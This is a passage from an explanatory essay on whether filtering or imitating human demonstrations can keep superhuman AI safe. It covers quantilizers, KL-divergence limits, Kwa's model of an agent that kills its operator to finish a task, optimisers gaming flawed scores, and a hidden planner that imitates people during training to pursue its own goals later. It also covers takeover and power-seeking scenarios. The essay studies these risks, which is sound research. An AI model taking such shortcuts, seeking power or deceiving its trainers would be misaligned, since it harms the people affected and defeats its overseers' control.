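The denominator N·p is the number of human attempts expected to pass the filter. A 1% limit requires N·p to be at least 300. With a billion clean attempts, p can be no lower than 3 × 10⁻⁷, roughly 5σ on a normal score. If each of the 117 billion people ever born had contributed one clean attempt, the threshold could rise only to about 5.8σ.

For a strongly superhuman result, N·p is below 1 by definition, so the limit is above 3 and rules out nothing, whatever the shape of the distribution's tail. A clean record of attempts at a task can therefore never certify a strongly superhuman result at that task. When some human attempts do pass the filter, the record gives no stronger guarantee than inspecting those attempts directly. If 300 pass and none is bad, applying the 3/N rule to those 300 gives the same 1% limit.

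The record of good behaviour can, however, be longer than the record of attempts at the task. Suppose that people have tried a new kind of puzzle only 1,000 times, and that a billion pieces of other work contain no sabotage. If sabotage is no likelier in puzzles than in other work, P(B) is at most 3 × 10⁻⁹. A solution that people would find once in a million attempts is strongly superhuman, since it is a thousand times rarer than the best result we would expect from 1,000 attempts, yet the probability of sabotage after filtering is still at most 0.3%. This limit fails if sabotage is likelier in puzzles, which is possible because a new task may offer temptations that the old work did not.

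Otherwise, someone has to argue that P(B) is tiny without having counted. For example, a harm might require five people to go wrong, each with a probability of 10⁻⁵, which would make P(B) 10⁻²⁵ if they were independent. But one person could persuade the other four, and the chance of that is surely far higher than 10⁻²⁵, so it determines the real value of P(B).

A clean record is even weaker evidence of safety when harms vary in size. A reader of *Quantilizers and Generative Models* objected that the guarantee depends on the hidden cost of each action having an upper limit. Taylor's theorem needs only the average cost, so single costs can be as large as you like. But the objection does apply to estimating that average from data. An act that people commit once in 10¹² attempts, and that costs 10¹² marks, adds one mark to the average, yet a billion demonstrations would have a 99.9% chance of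 containing no example of it. The post's author, Adam Jermyn, agreed with the objection and doubted that useful limits on the cost exist.

### A limit on KL divergence protects much less

The KL penalty that developers usually apply in reinforcement learning leaves the largest factor on any single output unrestricted. To find what a KL budget implies for B, we can reuse the formula for pass rates, with doing B in place of passing a threshold. The divergence is then at least Q(B)·ln(1/P(B)) minus a correction of no more than ln 2, so

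Q(B)·ln(1/P(B)) ≤ KL + ln 2.

The risk is therefore at most (KL + 0.69)/ln(1/P(B)). A filter that keeps one output in a million has a KL divergence of 13.8 nats. The table compares the limit on risk for that filter with the limit for an arbitrary policy with the same divergence.

| P(B) | Limit for the filter, P(B)/p | Limit from KL divergence alone |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 1% | 79% |
| 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁶ | 53% |
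| 10⁻²⁵ | 10⁻¹⁹ | 25% |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 10⁻⁹⁴ | 6% |

The right-hand column is not an artefact of a crude proof. A policy that spends all 13.8 nats on doing B more often gets within one percentage point of each figure. (The formula is much too generous when the divergence is small. At a divergence of zero the rate cannot change at all, but for P(B) = 10⁻⁶ the formula still permits 5%.)

Making a harm rarer under human behaviour barely helps under a KL budget, because the limit on risk depends on the logarithm of P(B). Squaring the probability, from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻²⁴, only halves the limit. Holding the risk to 1% with a budget of 13.8 nats would require a P(B) of around 10⁻⁶⁰⁰, whereas 10⁻⁸ is enough for the filter. A developer who reports only a policy's divergence has therefore said very little about rare harms, even if the policy was close to a filter.

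### The actual risk

So far we have assumed the worst about B. The exact chance of a bad act after filtering is

Q(B) = P(B)·P(kept | B)/p,

where P(kept | B) is the chance that a bad output passes the filter. The limit P(B)/p comes from setting that chance to 1. As in the plagiarism example, the risk stays at P(B) if the act is unrelated to the score, and falls if the act lowers it.

In the next table, P(B) is one in a million, and a bad act raises or lowers a normal score by a fixed amount. The last row gives the inherited limit.

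| Effect of the bad act on the score | Risk at 3σ | Risk at 5σ | Risk at 10σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers it by 1σ | 1 in 43 million | 1 in 290 million | 1 in 40 billion |
| None | 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Raises it by 1σ | 1 in 59,000 | 1 in 9,000 | 1 in 69 |
| Raises it by 2σ | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 213 | 99% |
| Inherited limit | 1 in 1,350 | no limit | no limit |

At 10σ, the inherited limit on the risk is a probability more than 10¹⁷ times greater than 1, so it rules nothing out. The true risk could be anywhere from one in 40 billion to near certainty. In this example, the result therefore "necessarily" makes the guarantee empty, but it isn't necessarily dangerous.

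The rows for acts that raise the score are still worrying. An advantage of 1σ is modest, since an ordinary essay with it would beat one without it about 76% of the time. But at 10σ, that advantage makes bad acts 15,000 times as common. Strict selection on a normally distributed score greatly amplifies any harm that helps a little, even if it doesn't guarantee success.

For scores with fatter tails, the same kind of advantage matters less. If scores are exponential and B adds twice the average score to the result, bad acts become about 7.4 (e²) times as common at every high threshold. With a Pareto score and α = 2, an act that doubles the score becomes four times as common. A fixed bonus added to a Pareto score makes almost no difference at a high threshold, because the tail is nearly flat there.

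Heavy tails also keep p from becoming so small. Suppose that people have made a million attempts, and that we have good reason, other than counting, to believe that P(B) is 10⁻¹². If scores are Pareto with α = 2, a result twice the human record has a p of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ and a limit of 4 in a million. A result a hundred times the record has a limit of 1%. If scores are normal, a result twice as far above the average as the record has a p of about 10⁻²¹, which puts the limit above 1, so it guarantees nothing. In a field with heavy-tailed results, a strongly superhuman result can come with a meaningful guarantee if P(B) is far below what we could establish by seeing no B in the same attempts.

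This doesn't make heavy tails safe. The high scores may be scoring errors, in which case the filter preserves the safety of ordinary behaviour but doesn't select anything good.

### Which bad acts pay

Many harms are unrelated to the score. A person who writes proofs might also insult colleagues, but insults don't affect whether a proof is valid, so selecting for valid proofs doesn't change how common insults are. Other harms lower the score, because the carelessness that causes them also makes the work worse.

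Harmful actions that raise the score tend to be shortcuts. In an example from MIRI's announcement, a system with the goal of reducing cancer rates could succeed by making people die of something else first. It could also raise its score by seizing resources, or by building a second system that maximises the score without restraint and handing the job over. Taylor hopes that a quantilizer will seldom choose any of these actions because they are all very unlikely under the base distribution. That is right for a mild filter, but a strict filter can select mostly harmful outputs. Suppose people would hand the job to an unrestrained maximiser that reaches the required result once in a billion attempts, and would reach it by honest work once in 10¹². Then about 99.9% of the outputs that pass the filter will involve the maximiser.

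Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote *Catastrophic Goodhart*, gives an example in *The murderous shortcut* (2024). An agent has to place N bricks in a row to build a tower while a human operator is present. At each step it places a normal brick with probability 1/4 or a wobbly brick with probability 1/4. With probability 10⁻²⁰ it kills the operator and also places a normal brick. Otherwise it does nothing. The filter keeps only runs that complete the tower.

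In one version of the game, both kinds of brick are fine. Killing the operator then helps only because that step also places a brick, and the operator will probably survive unless the tower has something like 10²⁰ steps. In the other version, the operator is clumsy and knocks the tower over if it contains a wobbly brick. A harmless run now has to place a normal brick every time, which has a probability of 4^(−N). Once the operator is dead, wobbly bricks are fine too, and each later step succeeds with probability 1/2. Adding up the runs in which the killing happens at the first step, the second step and so on gives about 4 × 10⁻²⁰ × 2^(−N). The odds that a successful run includes a killing are therefore about

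4 × 10⁻²⁰ × 2^N to 1.

The operator's death becomes more likely than not at 65 bricks, and at 75 bricks the odds in favour of it are about 1,500 to 1. For a tower of 1,000 bricks, the probability of killing at each step would have to be around 10⁻³⁰¹ to keep the operator safe.

In the version with the clumsy operator, the killing removes an obstacle for the rest of the task, so the advantage of killing doubles with every additional step. Kwa expects the same of real actions that increase an agent's power, such as copying itself onto a thousand servers. He found similar results in several variations, including one where the agent can kill only on its first turn and one where the operator knocks the tower over only some of the time.

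The model is very simple, and Kwa calls some of its assumptions unrealistic. The agent samples its actions independently, so a run of normal bricks doesn't make the next brick more likely to be normal. An imitator of builders would behave differently. If some builders always use normal bricks, selecting such a builder takes a fixed number of bits, just as selecting a skilled writer did, so the harmless route no longer becomes rarer with length. The shortcut is the more probable route when there is no skilled demonstrator to select, which is likely for strongly superhuman results.

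The formula for the exact risk also suggests that a designer can change the score so that bad outputs pass less often, instead of limiting how strict the filter is. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) does something like this for best-of-n sampling. Earlier work kept the distribution of selected answers close to the original model's. This paper instead subtracts a penalty from the reward model's score for answers that look uncertain. It learns the penalty only from school mathematics problems and tests it on other mathematics problems and on unrelated reasoning tasks. A penalty of this kind lowers P(kept | B) only if bad outputs look unusual to the model that sets it, and a competent shortcut might not look unusual.

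### Carey's conditions

Carey asks when quantilization is the best choice, and his answer depends on what the score can leave out. He writes the true value as U + I, where U is the score and I is everything the score omits. He assumes demonstrators do reasonably well on the omitted part, so the average of I among their outputs is at least −k. He then compares the guarantees of a quantilizer, a plain imitator and an optimiser that always takes the highest-scoring output.

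If I cannot exceed some limit c, a quantilizer has the best guarantee. True value is then at least the average score of the kept outputs minus

k/q + c·(1−q)/q.

The term with c is needed because small gains on most essays can offset large losses on a few, which keeps the average loss small. Let k be 0.1 marks, c be 1 mark and q be 1%. The writers' omitted value could be +1 for 99% of essays and −109 for the other 1%, which averages −0.1. If that 1% is also the highest-scoring 1%, the filter loses 109 marks. When the omitted value can never be positive, c is zero and the loss is at most 10 marks.

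If I can be arbitrarily good but never worse than −c, the best guarantee comes from either the optimiser, which loses at most c, or the imitator, which loses at most k. If I has no limit in either direction, only exact imitation has any guarantee. A huge benefit on some outputs could cancel a huge harm on others in the demonstrators' average, so any change in the proportions of those outputs might be a disaster.

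For an agent that acts freely in the world, the last case seems the most realistic, because its actions can have large good and bad consequences that nobody has scored. The quantilizer's case fits narrow tasks better. It requires that the score covers the benefits, that the demonstrators don't habitually cause the harms the score omits, and that results a little better than human are good enough. One reader of *Quantilizers and Generative Models* made the related point that quantilizers were never supposed to be safer than the imitator itself, only safer than systems that don't imitate anyone, when the demonstrations are safe and the task needs little filtering.

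Carey tested the idea on three tasks, each with a score that omits something important.

| Task | Recordings | Score given to the agent | True objective | What the optimiser did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Distance to the right | Reach the finish line quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Forward lean | Stay up and move forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
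| Video Pinball | 380 | Points in the game | Points, minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

He trained the quantilizers to copy only the highest-scoring recordings. The optimisers, which learned by reinforcement, reached high scores but low true performance on all three tasks, and the quantilizers beat them every time. The quantilizers did much less well against plain imitation. In Hopper, a quantilizer that copied the top 1% was substantially better than the imitator, but those that copied larger fractions were not. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers were somewhat worse than the imitator. According to the abstract, quantilization outperformed the baselines, but this is true only if imitation is not counted as a baseline.

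Video Pinball was the only one of the three tasks for which the theory gives a guarantee, since trapping the ball can only reduce the true value, but quantilizers did better on another task. Carey says practice may depart from theory because the quantilizer learns from a sample of demonstrations instead of the whole distribution, and because it only approximates the behaviour it copies. The sample is tiny at strict settings. The top 1% of 380 recordings is about four games, which is too few for a network to learn to play well.

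The experiments also provide little evidence about strongly superhuman results. A sample of 3,835 recordings allows at most about 12 bits of selection, and the quantilizers copied only recordings that people had produced.

### Choosing the fraction

Even where the theorem applies, somebody has to pick q. If the filter is too loose, it lets in so many mediocre outputs that the average is mediocre too. If it is too strict, everything that passes may have a high hidden cost. There may also be no good choice of q, because the score is flawed and only harmful outputs score highly.

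One alternative is to keep every output that scores within, say, 10% of the best possible score. This avoids the mediocre outputs but gives up the guarantee, because nothing limits how rare the kept outputs are under P. If only stolen essays get within 10% of full marks, the program will submit a stolen essay every time, even if its writers stole only one essay in a trillion.

Another option is to discard the very top as well. Suppose that stolen essays all score in the top 0.01%. A filter that discards the top 0.1% and keeps the next 1% returns no stolen essays, and if scores are normally distributed, the essays it keeps still average 2.56σ above the mean, compared with 2.67σ for the ordinary top-1% filter. The inherited limit doesn't improve, because the filter still makes each kept essay 100 times as likely, and it would be no safer than the ordinary filter if the stolen essays were in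 the band it keeps. Discarding the top is a sensible precaution when harm gets more common towards the extreme, but it also discards strongly superhuman results, which are at the extreme too.

### Harm that builds up over a sequence

Applying a quantilizer at every step of a task gives a guarantee that weakens exponentially with the number of steps. Vanessa Kosoy proposed a less pessimistic version that assumes harm comes from particular situations and adds up over time. *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (2018) describes her method for finding the best policy under that assumption.

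The setting is a process with a finite number of states. In each state the agent chooses an action, and the action affects which state comes next. Each state has a known reward R and an unknown penalty that is never negative. All we know about the penalties is that they average η or less along the demonstrator's path, with later steps counting for less. Let Z_π(s) be the share of time that a policy π spends in state s, and Z_σ(s) the share that the demonstrator spends there. In the worst case, the entire penalty is on the state that π visits most often relative to the demonstrator. The best policy is therefore the one that maximises

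average reward − η · (largest value of Z_π(s)/Z_σ(s)).

Suppose a delivery robot learned from a driver who took the main road 99% of the time, for a reward of 1, and a shortcut 1% of the time, for a reward of 3. A robot that always takes the shortcut does so 100 times as often as the driver did, so its average hidden penalty could be up to 100 times the driver's. If the driver's hidden penalty averages 0.01, always taking the shortcut guarantees at least 3 − 100 × 0.01 = 2, compared with 1.01 for copying the driver. If the driver's penalty averages 0.05, always taking the shortcut could be worth as little as −2, so the robot should copy the driver, which guarantees at least 0.97.

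The ratio here compares time spent in a state, not the probability of an entire sequence of actions. If a policy spends at most ten times as long as the demonstrator in any state, its total penalty is at most ten times the demonstrator's, however long the task is. Finding the best policy is not much harder than ordinary planning, since linear programming does it exactly in time polynomial in the size of the problem. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, the best policy may have to choose randomly between actions, because mixing them can lower the largest ratio.

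The assumption about harm rules out some serious cases. Ten messages that are harmless one at a time may together contain instructions for something dangerous, and that harm can't be assigned to any single state. Kosoy's result still applies if each state includes the entire history, but the number of states then grows exponentially with the length of the task. The ratio also becomes one between probabilities of whole histories, so it can grow exponentially too.

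Each of these guarantees covers the worst imaginable cost, including costs that no realistic harm would have. A designer could instead train a second model to look for costs that the demonstrators rarely incur and the new policy often does, and train the policy against that model. This would be much easier to build and would permit stricter selection for the same estimated risk, but it would protect only against harms that the second model can learn to recognise. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the original design as more of a theoretical tool for thinking about these problems than something people could build.

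## Can superhuman results be reached with less selection?

Strict filtering weakens the inherited guarantee because the results it keeps are rare under the base distribution. A developer might avoid this by making good results common before filtering. The developer could have the imitator take its most likely action at every step, have many copies of it work together for a long time, or retrain it on its own selected outputs. Each method produces a new base distribution, so the demonstrators' record may no longer apply.

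### Playing the crowd's favourite move

*Temperature* is a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most likely options. At temperature τ, a program raises each option's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so they sum to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, and near zero the program almost always takes the most likely option.

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) used this setting to get chess models to play better than the people they learned from. It started from about a billion games on the website Lichess and trained three models, on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The models saw only the moves and the result, never a board or the rules. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two reached ratings of roughly 1450 to 1500, and the third did not exceed 1500. By the Elo formula, a player rated 1450 would score about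 93% against a player rated 1000, the highest rating in the first model's training games.

These models are superhuman only relative to their own demonstrators. Zhang and Malach (2024), in a blog post also called *Transcendence*, put the average player's rating at around 1500. They also mention an older model, Maia 1, which learned from players rated 1100 to 1200 and plays at about 1500.

Their explanation is that weak players make different mistakes. Suppose two players each find the right move 40% of the time, and otherwise each makes a different mistake. A model that imitates both gives the right move a 40% probability and each mistake 30%. At a low temperature it almost always plays the right move, although both players usually miss it. If both players made the same mistake, the model would give that mistake 60% and almost always play it.

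If the temperature isn't lowered, an imitator that mixes its demonstrators equally cannot beat the best of them, because its average result is the average of theirs. Zhang and colleagues prove that a low temperature lets it beat the best demonstrator if and only if always choosing the most likely action would. In their chess games, lowering the temperature raised the average chance of winning after a move from 37.8% to 40.0%, as estimated by the engine Stockfish. Most of the gain came from large improvements in a few positions.

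Zhang and colleagues think the third model failed because its data were less varied. They suggest that a 1000-rated player is like a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player is not like a 2000-rated player who makes random mistakes. Moves varied less in the games with higher caps, though the comparison covers only positions that many games share. Three models are also too few to establish the explanation.

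A low temperature reduces computing time but not divergence. Always taking an option that has probability m produces a divergence of log₂(1/m) bits. In one test, the first model averaged 38 moves per game. If its most likely move had a probability of 50% each time, always playing that move would produce a divergence of 38 bits over an average game, the same as a filter that keeps one game in 275 billion.

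The effect on safety depends on what kind of harm we consider. Let m be the probability of the likeliest option at some step, and P(B) the probability of a bad act at that step. At a temperature τ below 1, the probability of the bad act is at most

(P(B)/m)^(1/τ).

If the favourite has a probability of 50%, halving the temperature to 0.5 cuts the probability of a 1-in-10,000 act to at most 1 in 25 million. Lowering the temperature therefore makes rare mistakes rarer, whereas a filter can make them more common. But the limit applies to one step at a time. A series of favourite moves can lead to a position that no demonstrator has faced, where the record contains no evidence about what the imitator will do.

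The same formula gives no protection when a program looks for the most likely whole text. Suppose a writer plagiarises one essay in 10,000, and a tenth of those plagiarised essays are copies of the same famous one. That text has a probability of one in 100,000, while any particular original essay has a probability of perhaps 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so the most likely essay is the plagiarised one. Lowering the temperature word by word would usually avoid this, because the famous essay's opening words are rarer than ordinary ones.

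A low temperature also removes brilliant moves, because they are rare too. In the example above, the odds of a move like AlphaGo's Move 37 would also fall from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 25 million. Zhang and colleagues say their results offer no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) similarly argued that, in general, when imitators beat people, they typically do so by doing what people do faster and more reliably.

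### What people know between them

An imitator can also combine more knowledge than any single demonstrator has. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, gives five reasons why an imitator might do better than people. One is that it can average away their mistakes. Another is that people mostly write about what they know, so a model that predicts the usual answer will answer questions about water like a hydrologist and questions about insects like an entomologist.

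His third reason is that a model can combine knowledge that is split between people. Imagine a machine with three switches, each of which adds a fixed number to a total when up and subtracts it when down. Anna sees a total of 8 with all switches up and 4 with only the second down, so she learns that the second switch is worth 2. Ben sees 8 with all switches up and 6 with only the third down, so he learns that the third is worth 1. Neither can work out the total with both of those switches down. A model that learns from both people can subtract the two drops, 4 and 2, from 8 and correctly predict a total of 2.

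The fourth reason is that a model may notice patterns people miss. A model trained on astronomers' records might predict Venus's position better than the astronomers could. Cunningham expects the model's answer to depend on the request. If asked where Venus will be, it would answer as a person would, but if asked to continue a log of observations, it might give the true position.

The last reason is *tacit knowledge*, which people can use but can't explain. People can often recognise a persuasive text that they couldn't write, so a model that learns their judgements can search for texts they would rate highly. This search still requires selection, so scoring errors cause the same problems here.

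Cunningham distinguishes beating the best person on average from beating the best person for each question. Averaging and specialisation can achieve the first, but the second requires one of the other three mechanisms. When he wrote, he found little evidence of the second, partly because many tests are scored against human answers. He also shows that imitation can make a model worse than its demonstrators. If Anna and Ben also write down guesses about things they haven't seen, the model may learn an average of their guesses instead of what each of them knows.

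A model can combine its demonstrators' knowledge without selection, because the combined answer is its ordinary output. The demonstrators' records may still not cover that answer. If Anna knows half of a dangerous recipe and Ben knows the other half, neither could have carried it out, so their clean records are no evidence of what a model that knows both halves would do.

### More hours and more people

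Suppose a researcher has a one-in-ten-million chance of finding a certain proof in a day. Selecting a successful day from an imitator of her takes 23 bits. A team of 10,000 people who each work 250 days a year for ten years puts in 25 million days. If every day had the same chance of success, the team would have a 92% chance of finding the proof.

But if the team only makes separate attempts, this is best-of-n with n = 25 million, and the same limit of n·P(B) applies to harm. If one working day in a billion includes an act of sabotage, the chance of at least one act in ten years is at most 2.5%.

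A team does much better when its members build on each other's work. Suppose the proof has 100 steps, and a researcher who knows the previous steps has a 1% chance of finding the next one in a day. The probability of finding every step at the first try is 10⁻²⁰⁰. A team of 1,000 who share each step as soon as someone finds it will almost always finish in about 100 days, or 100,000 working days. The probability of sabotage is then at most 0.01%. As with stepwise selection within one task, this works only if people can recognise a correct step, and a harm that depends on a particular choice at every step could still become far more common.

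Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a way to build such a team from imitations of one person. The person has an hour to answer a question and can pass parts of it to assistants, each an imitation of her with its own hour and its own assistants. With ten assistants each and six levels below her, the answer draws on about 1.1 million hours of work, though no one involved does anything she wouldn't do in an ordinary hour.

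To build this, a developer first trains a model to predict her answers and gives it to her as an assistant. The developer then trains a new model on the answers she gives with its help, and repeats the process. Each round adds roughly one level to the tree. The method depends on whether problems can be divided into hour-long pieces. Writing a large program may not divide this way, since someone who could pass on only notes would probably work less well than someone who remembered the whole project.

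Selecting the best researcher also takes a fixed number of bits, and making a million copies of her requires no further selection. In *The Duplicator*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, copies of the biochemist Jennifer Doudna pursue experiments she has no time for and specialise in physics or computer science.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that imitating people does not keep a model at their level, because imitators could use fast search programs, combine more knowledge than any one person has, and exchange information between millions of copies much faster than people can talk. The paper adds that an imitator might exceed human abilities just by copying itself, if it were motivated to do so.

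### The case that imitators are probably safe

Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that even a very advanced imitator would be unlikely to cause human extinction. Nobody has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people with that control would allow extinction. A model that took control and then allowed extinction would therefore be imitating people very poorly, when it was trained to imitate them well.

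Most of the paper responds to six arguments that training could still go wrong. David Krueger suggested that "achieve this goal optimally" is often a simpler idea than "achieve it as a person would", so a model might learn the first. Cohen and Hutter reply that optimal planning would include taking over the world to ensure success. Even the most careful human work looks nothing like that, so the data would be evidence against the idea. A model could still predict human behaviour in most situations and optimal behaviour in a few, but they consider this explanation of the data needlessly complicated.

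In the theorem by Cohen and colleagues, the ideal imitator always gives some probability to switching to a near-optimal policy after an unprecedented event. This is compatible with the claim above if that probability is small. At 40 bits, an imitator would switch about once in 10¹² such events without further optimisation. A reinforcement learner that gained from the switch could make it reliably with about 40 bits of divergence from the imitator. Cohen and Hutter's argument therefore applies to imitators that nobody has optimised further.

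Another of the six arguments is that a model might infer that it is writing the part of a superintelligence in a story, and continue the story by taking over the world. Cohen and Hutter answer that the story's human author wouldn't know how to take over the world, so the model would only describe a takeover. This reply assumes a human author, but *Conditioning Predictive Models* discusses a model that attributes its text to a real AI, whose abilities could exceed a human author's.

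They also consider a hidden planner that imitates people during training so that it can pursue its own goals afterwards. During training, its only useful function would be to approve the imitation, which a fixed "yes" could do equally well, so further training should gradually remove the planner. They concede that this argument is not conclusive, because it depends on the network's design.

The paper doesn't discuss running imitators very fast or in large numbers. Cohen discussed this in an earlier online post, *Just Imitate Humans?*, which proposes recording what a group of people in a house type at a computer and training a model to do the same. He asks whether such imitators could police the world well enough to prevent dangerous AI. He thinks this would be fairly safe, and gives the imitators' speed and numbers as reasons it could work.

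However, imitators that police the world would have a power that no demonstrator has ever had. The paper's argument relies on nobody having gained total control over humanity, so there is no record of what people do once they have it. Few people would choose extinction, but some might well choose to rule everyone else. A supporter could answer that power would be spread over many imitators and grow gradually, and that operators would control what each imitator sees. That argument depends on how the system is organised, which the evidence about individual people doesn't settle.

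Running an imitator for a long time raises a similar problem. The guarantee in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* covers events that would have been unlikely if the demonstrator had acted the whole time. An imitator that thinks a thousand times faster than a person does a thousand years of thinking in one year. Nobody knows what a person would do after thinking for that long, so it is unclear which events the guarantee covers.

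### Selecting, retraining and selecting again

A developer can keep the top fraction q of a model's outputs, train the model to imitate them, and then keep the top fraction q of the new outputs. Reinforcement learning also changes a model in many small steps. If every retraining reproduces the kept outputs exactly, then

P₁(y) ≤ P₀(y)/q, P₂(y) ≤ P₁(y)/q ≤ P₀(y)/q², and so on,

so after k rounds the model can be up to q^(−k) times as likely as the original to produce any output. The table uses q = 10% and normally distributed scores, with 1,000 outputs kept in each round. The limit on harm assumes that the original probability was one in a billion.

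| Rounds | Threshold | Largest factor | Limit on harm | Draws in rounds | Draws with a single filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3σ | 10 | 1 in 100 million | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 3.1σ | 1,000 | 1 in a million | 30,000 | 1 million |
| 6 | 4.75σ | 1 million | 0.1% | 60,000 | 1 billion |
| 10 | 6.4σ | 10 billion | none | 100,000 | 10 trillion |

Ten mild rounds of selection weaken the guarantee exactly as much as one filter that keeps the top one in ten billion. Using several rounds only reduces the computing needed, so, as with stepwise selection, a small number of draws doesn't mean a small departure from human behaviour.

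Real retraining does not copy the kept outputs exactly, so the model can move much further from the original. A model trained on 1,000 good essays learns what they have in common and writes new ones, some better than any of the 1,000. Suppose each retraining moves the average score up to the average of the kept outputs and restores the original spread. With q = 10%, each round then adds 1.75σ, and after ten rounds the average output is 17.5σ above the original average. The divergence from the original model is about 220 bits, compared with 33 for exact copying, and the q^(−k) cap does not apply. Repeated rounds can therefore produce strongly superhuman results, but the original guarantee no longer covers them.

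Each retraining can also add mistakes of its own. Suppose the first imitator gives a probability of ε to an act that the person never performs, and each retraining adds another ε. If bᵢ is the probability after round i, then

bᵢ ≤ bᵢ₋₁/q + ε.

If ε is 1 in 10,000 and q is 10%, the limit is 0.11% after one round, 1.1% after two and 11% after three. After four rounds there is no limit, even though the demonstrators never performed the act.

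### A new distribution made of familiar parts

The main objection to all these methods is that the new base distribution has no record of safe behaviour. For example, a group of a million imitators has never existed. One reply is that its parts do have a record, since each imitator in Christiano's tree does only an hour of one person's ordinary work.

This answer works for harms that require some part to misbehave. If an hour of work includes a harmful act with probability ε, the chance of any harmful act among N hours is at most N·ε, regardless of how the hours are combined. To keep that chance below 1% for the tree of 1.1 million hours, ε must be below about one in 110 million. By the 3/N rule for clean records, establishing this takes about 330 million hours without a harmful act, or about 4,000 working lives. No single person could provide such a record, but a large profession could,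 if the imitated person is a typical member of it.

The limit also assumes that each imitator behaves as the person would in the situations it faces. An imitator deep in the tree may receive questions that no one would ever ask the person. Other imitators can check its answers, but they imitate the same person and are likely to miss the same errors.

An organisation can cause harm without any member misbehaving or intending it, because each sees only a small piece of the work. Records of individual conduct therefore can't be used to bound the risk of such harms. The records of companies, armies and governments would be more relevant, but they are much less reassuring than those of most individuals.

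The answer is weakest for retraining, because a retrained model has no familiar parts. A developer can inspect its outputs and start a new record, but that record covers only harms an inspector can recognise, in situations like those tested. The developer also needs a new record after every round of retraining.
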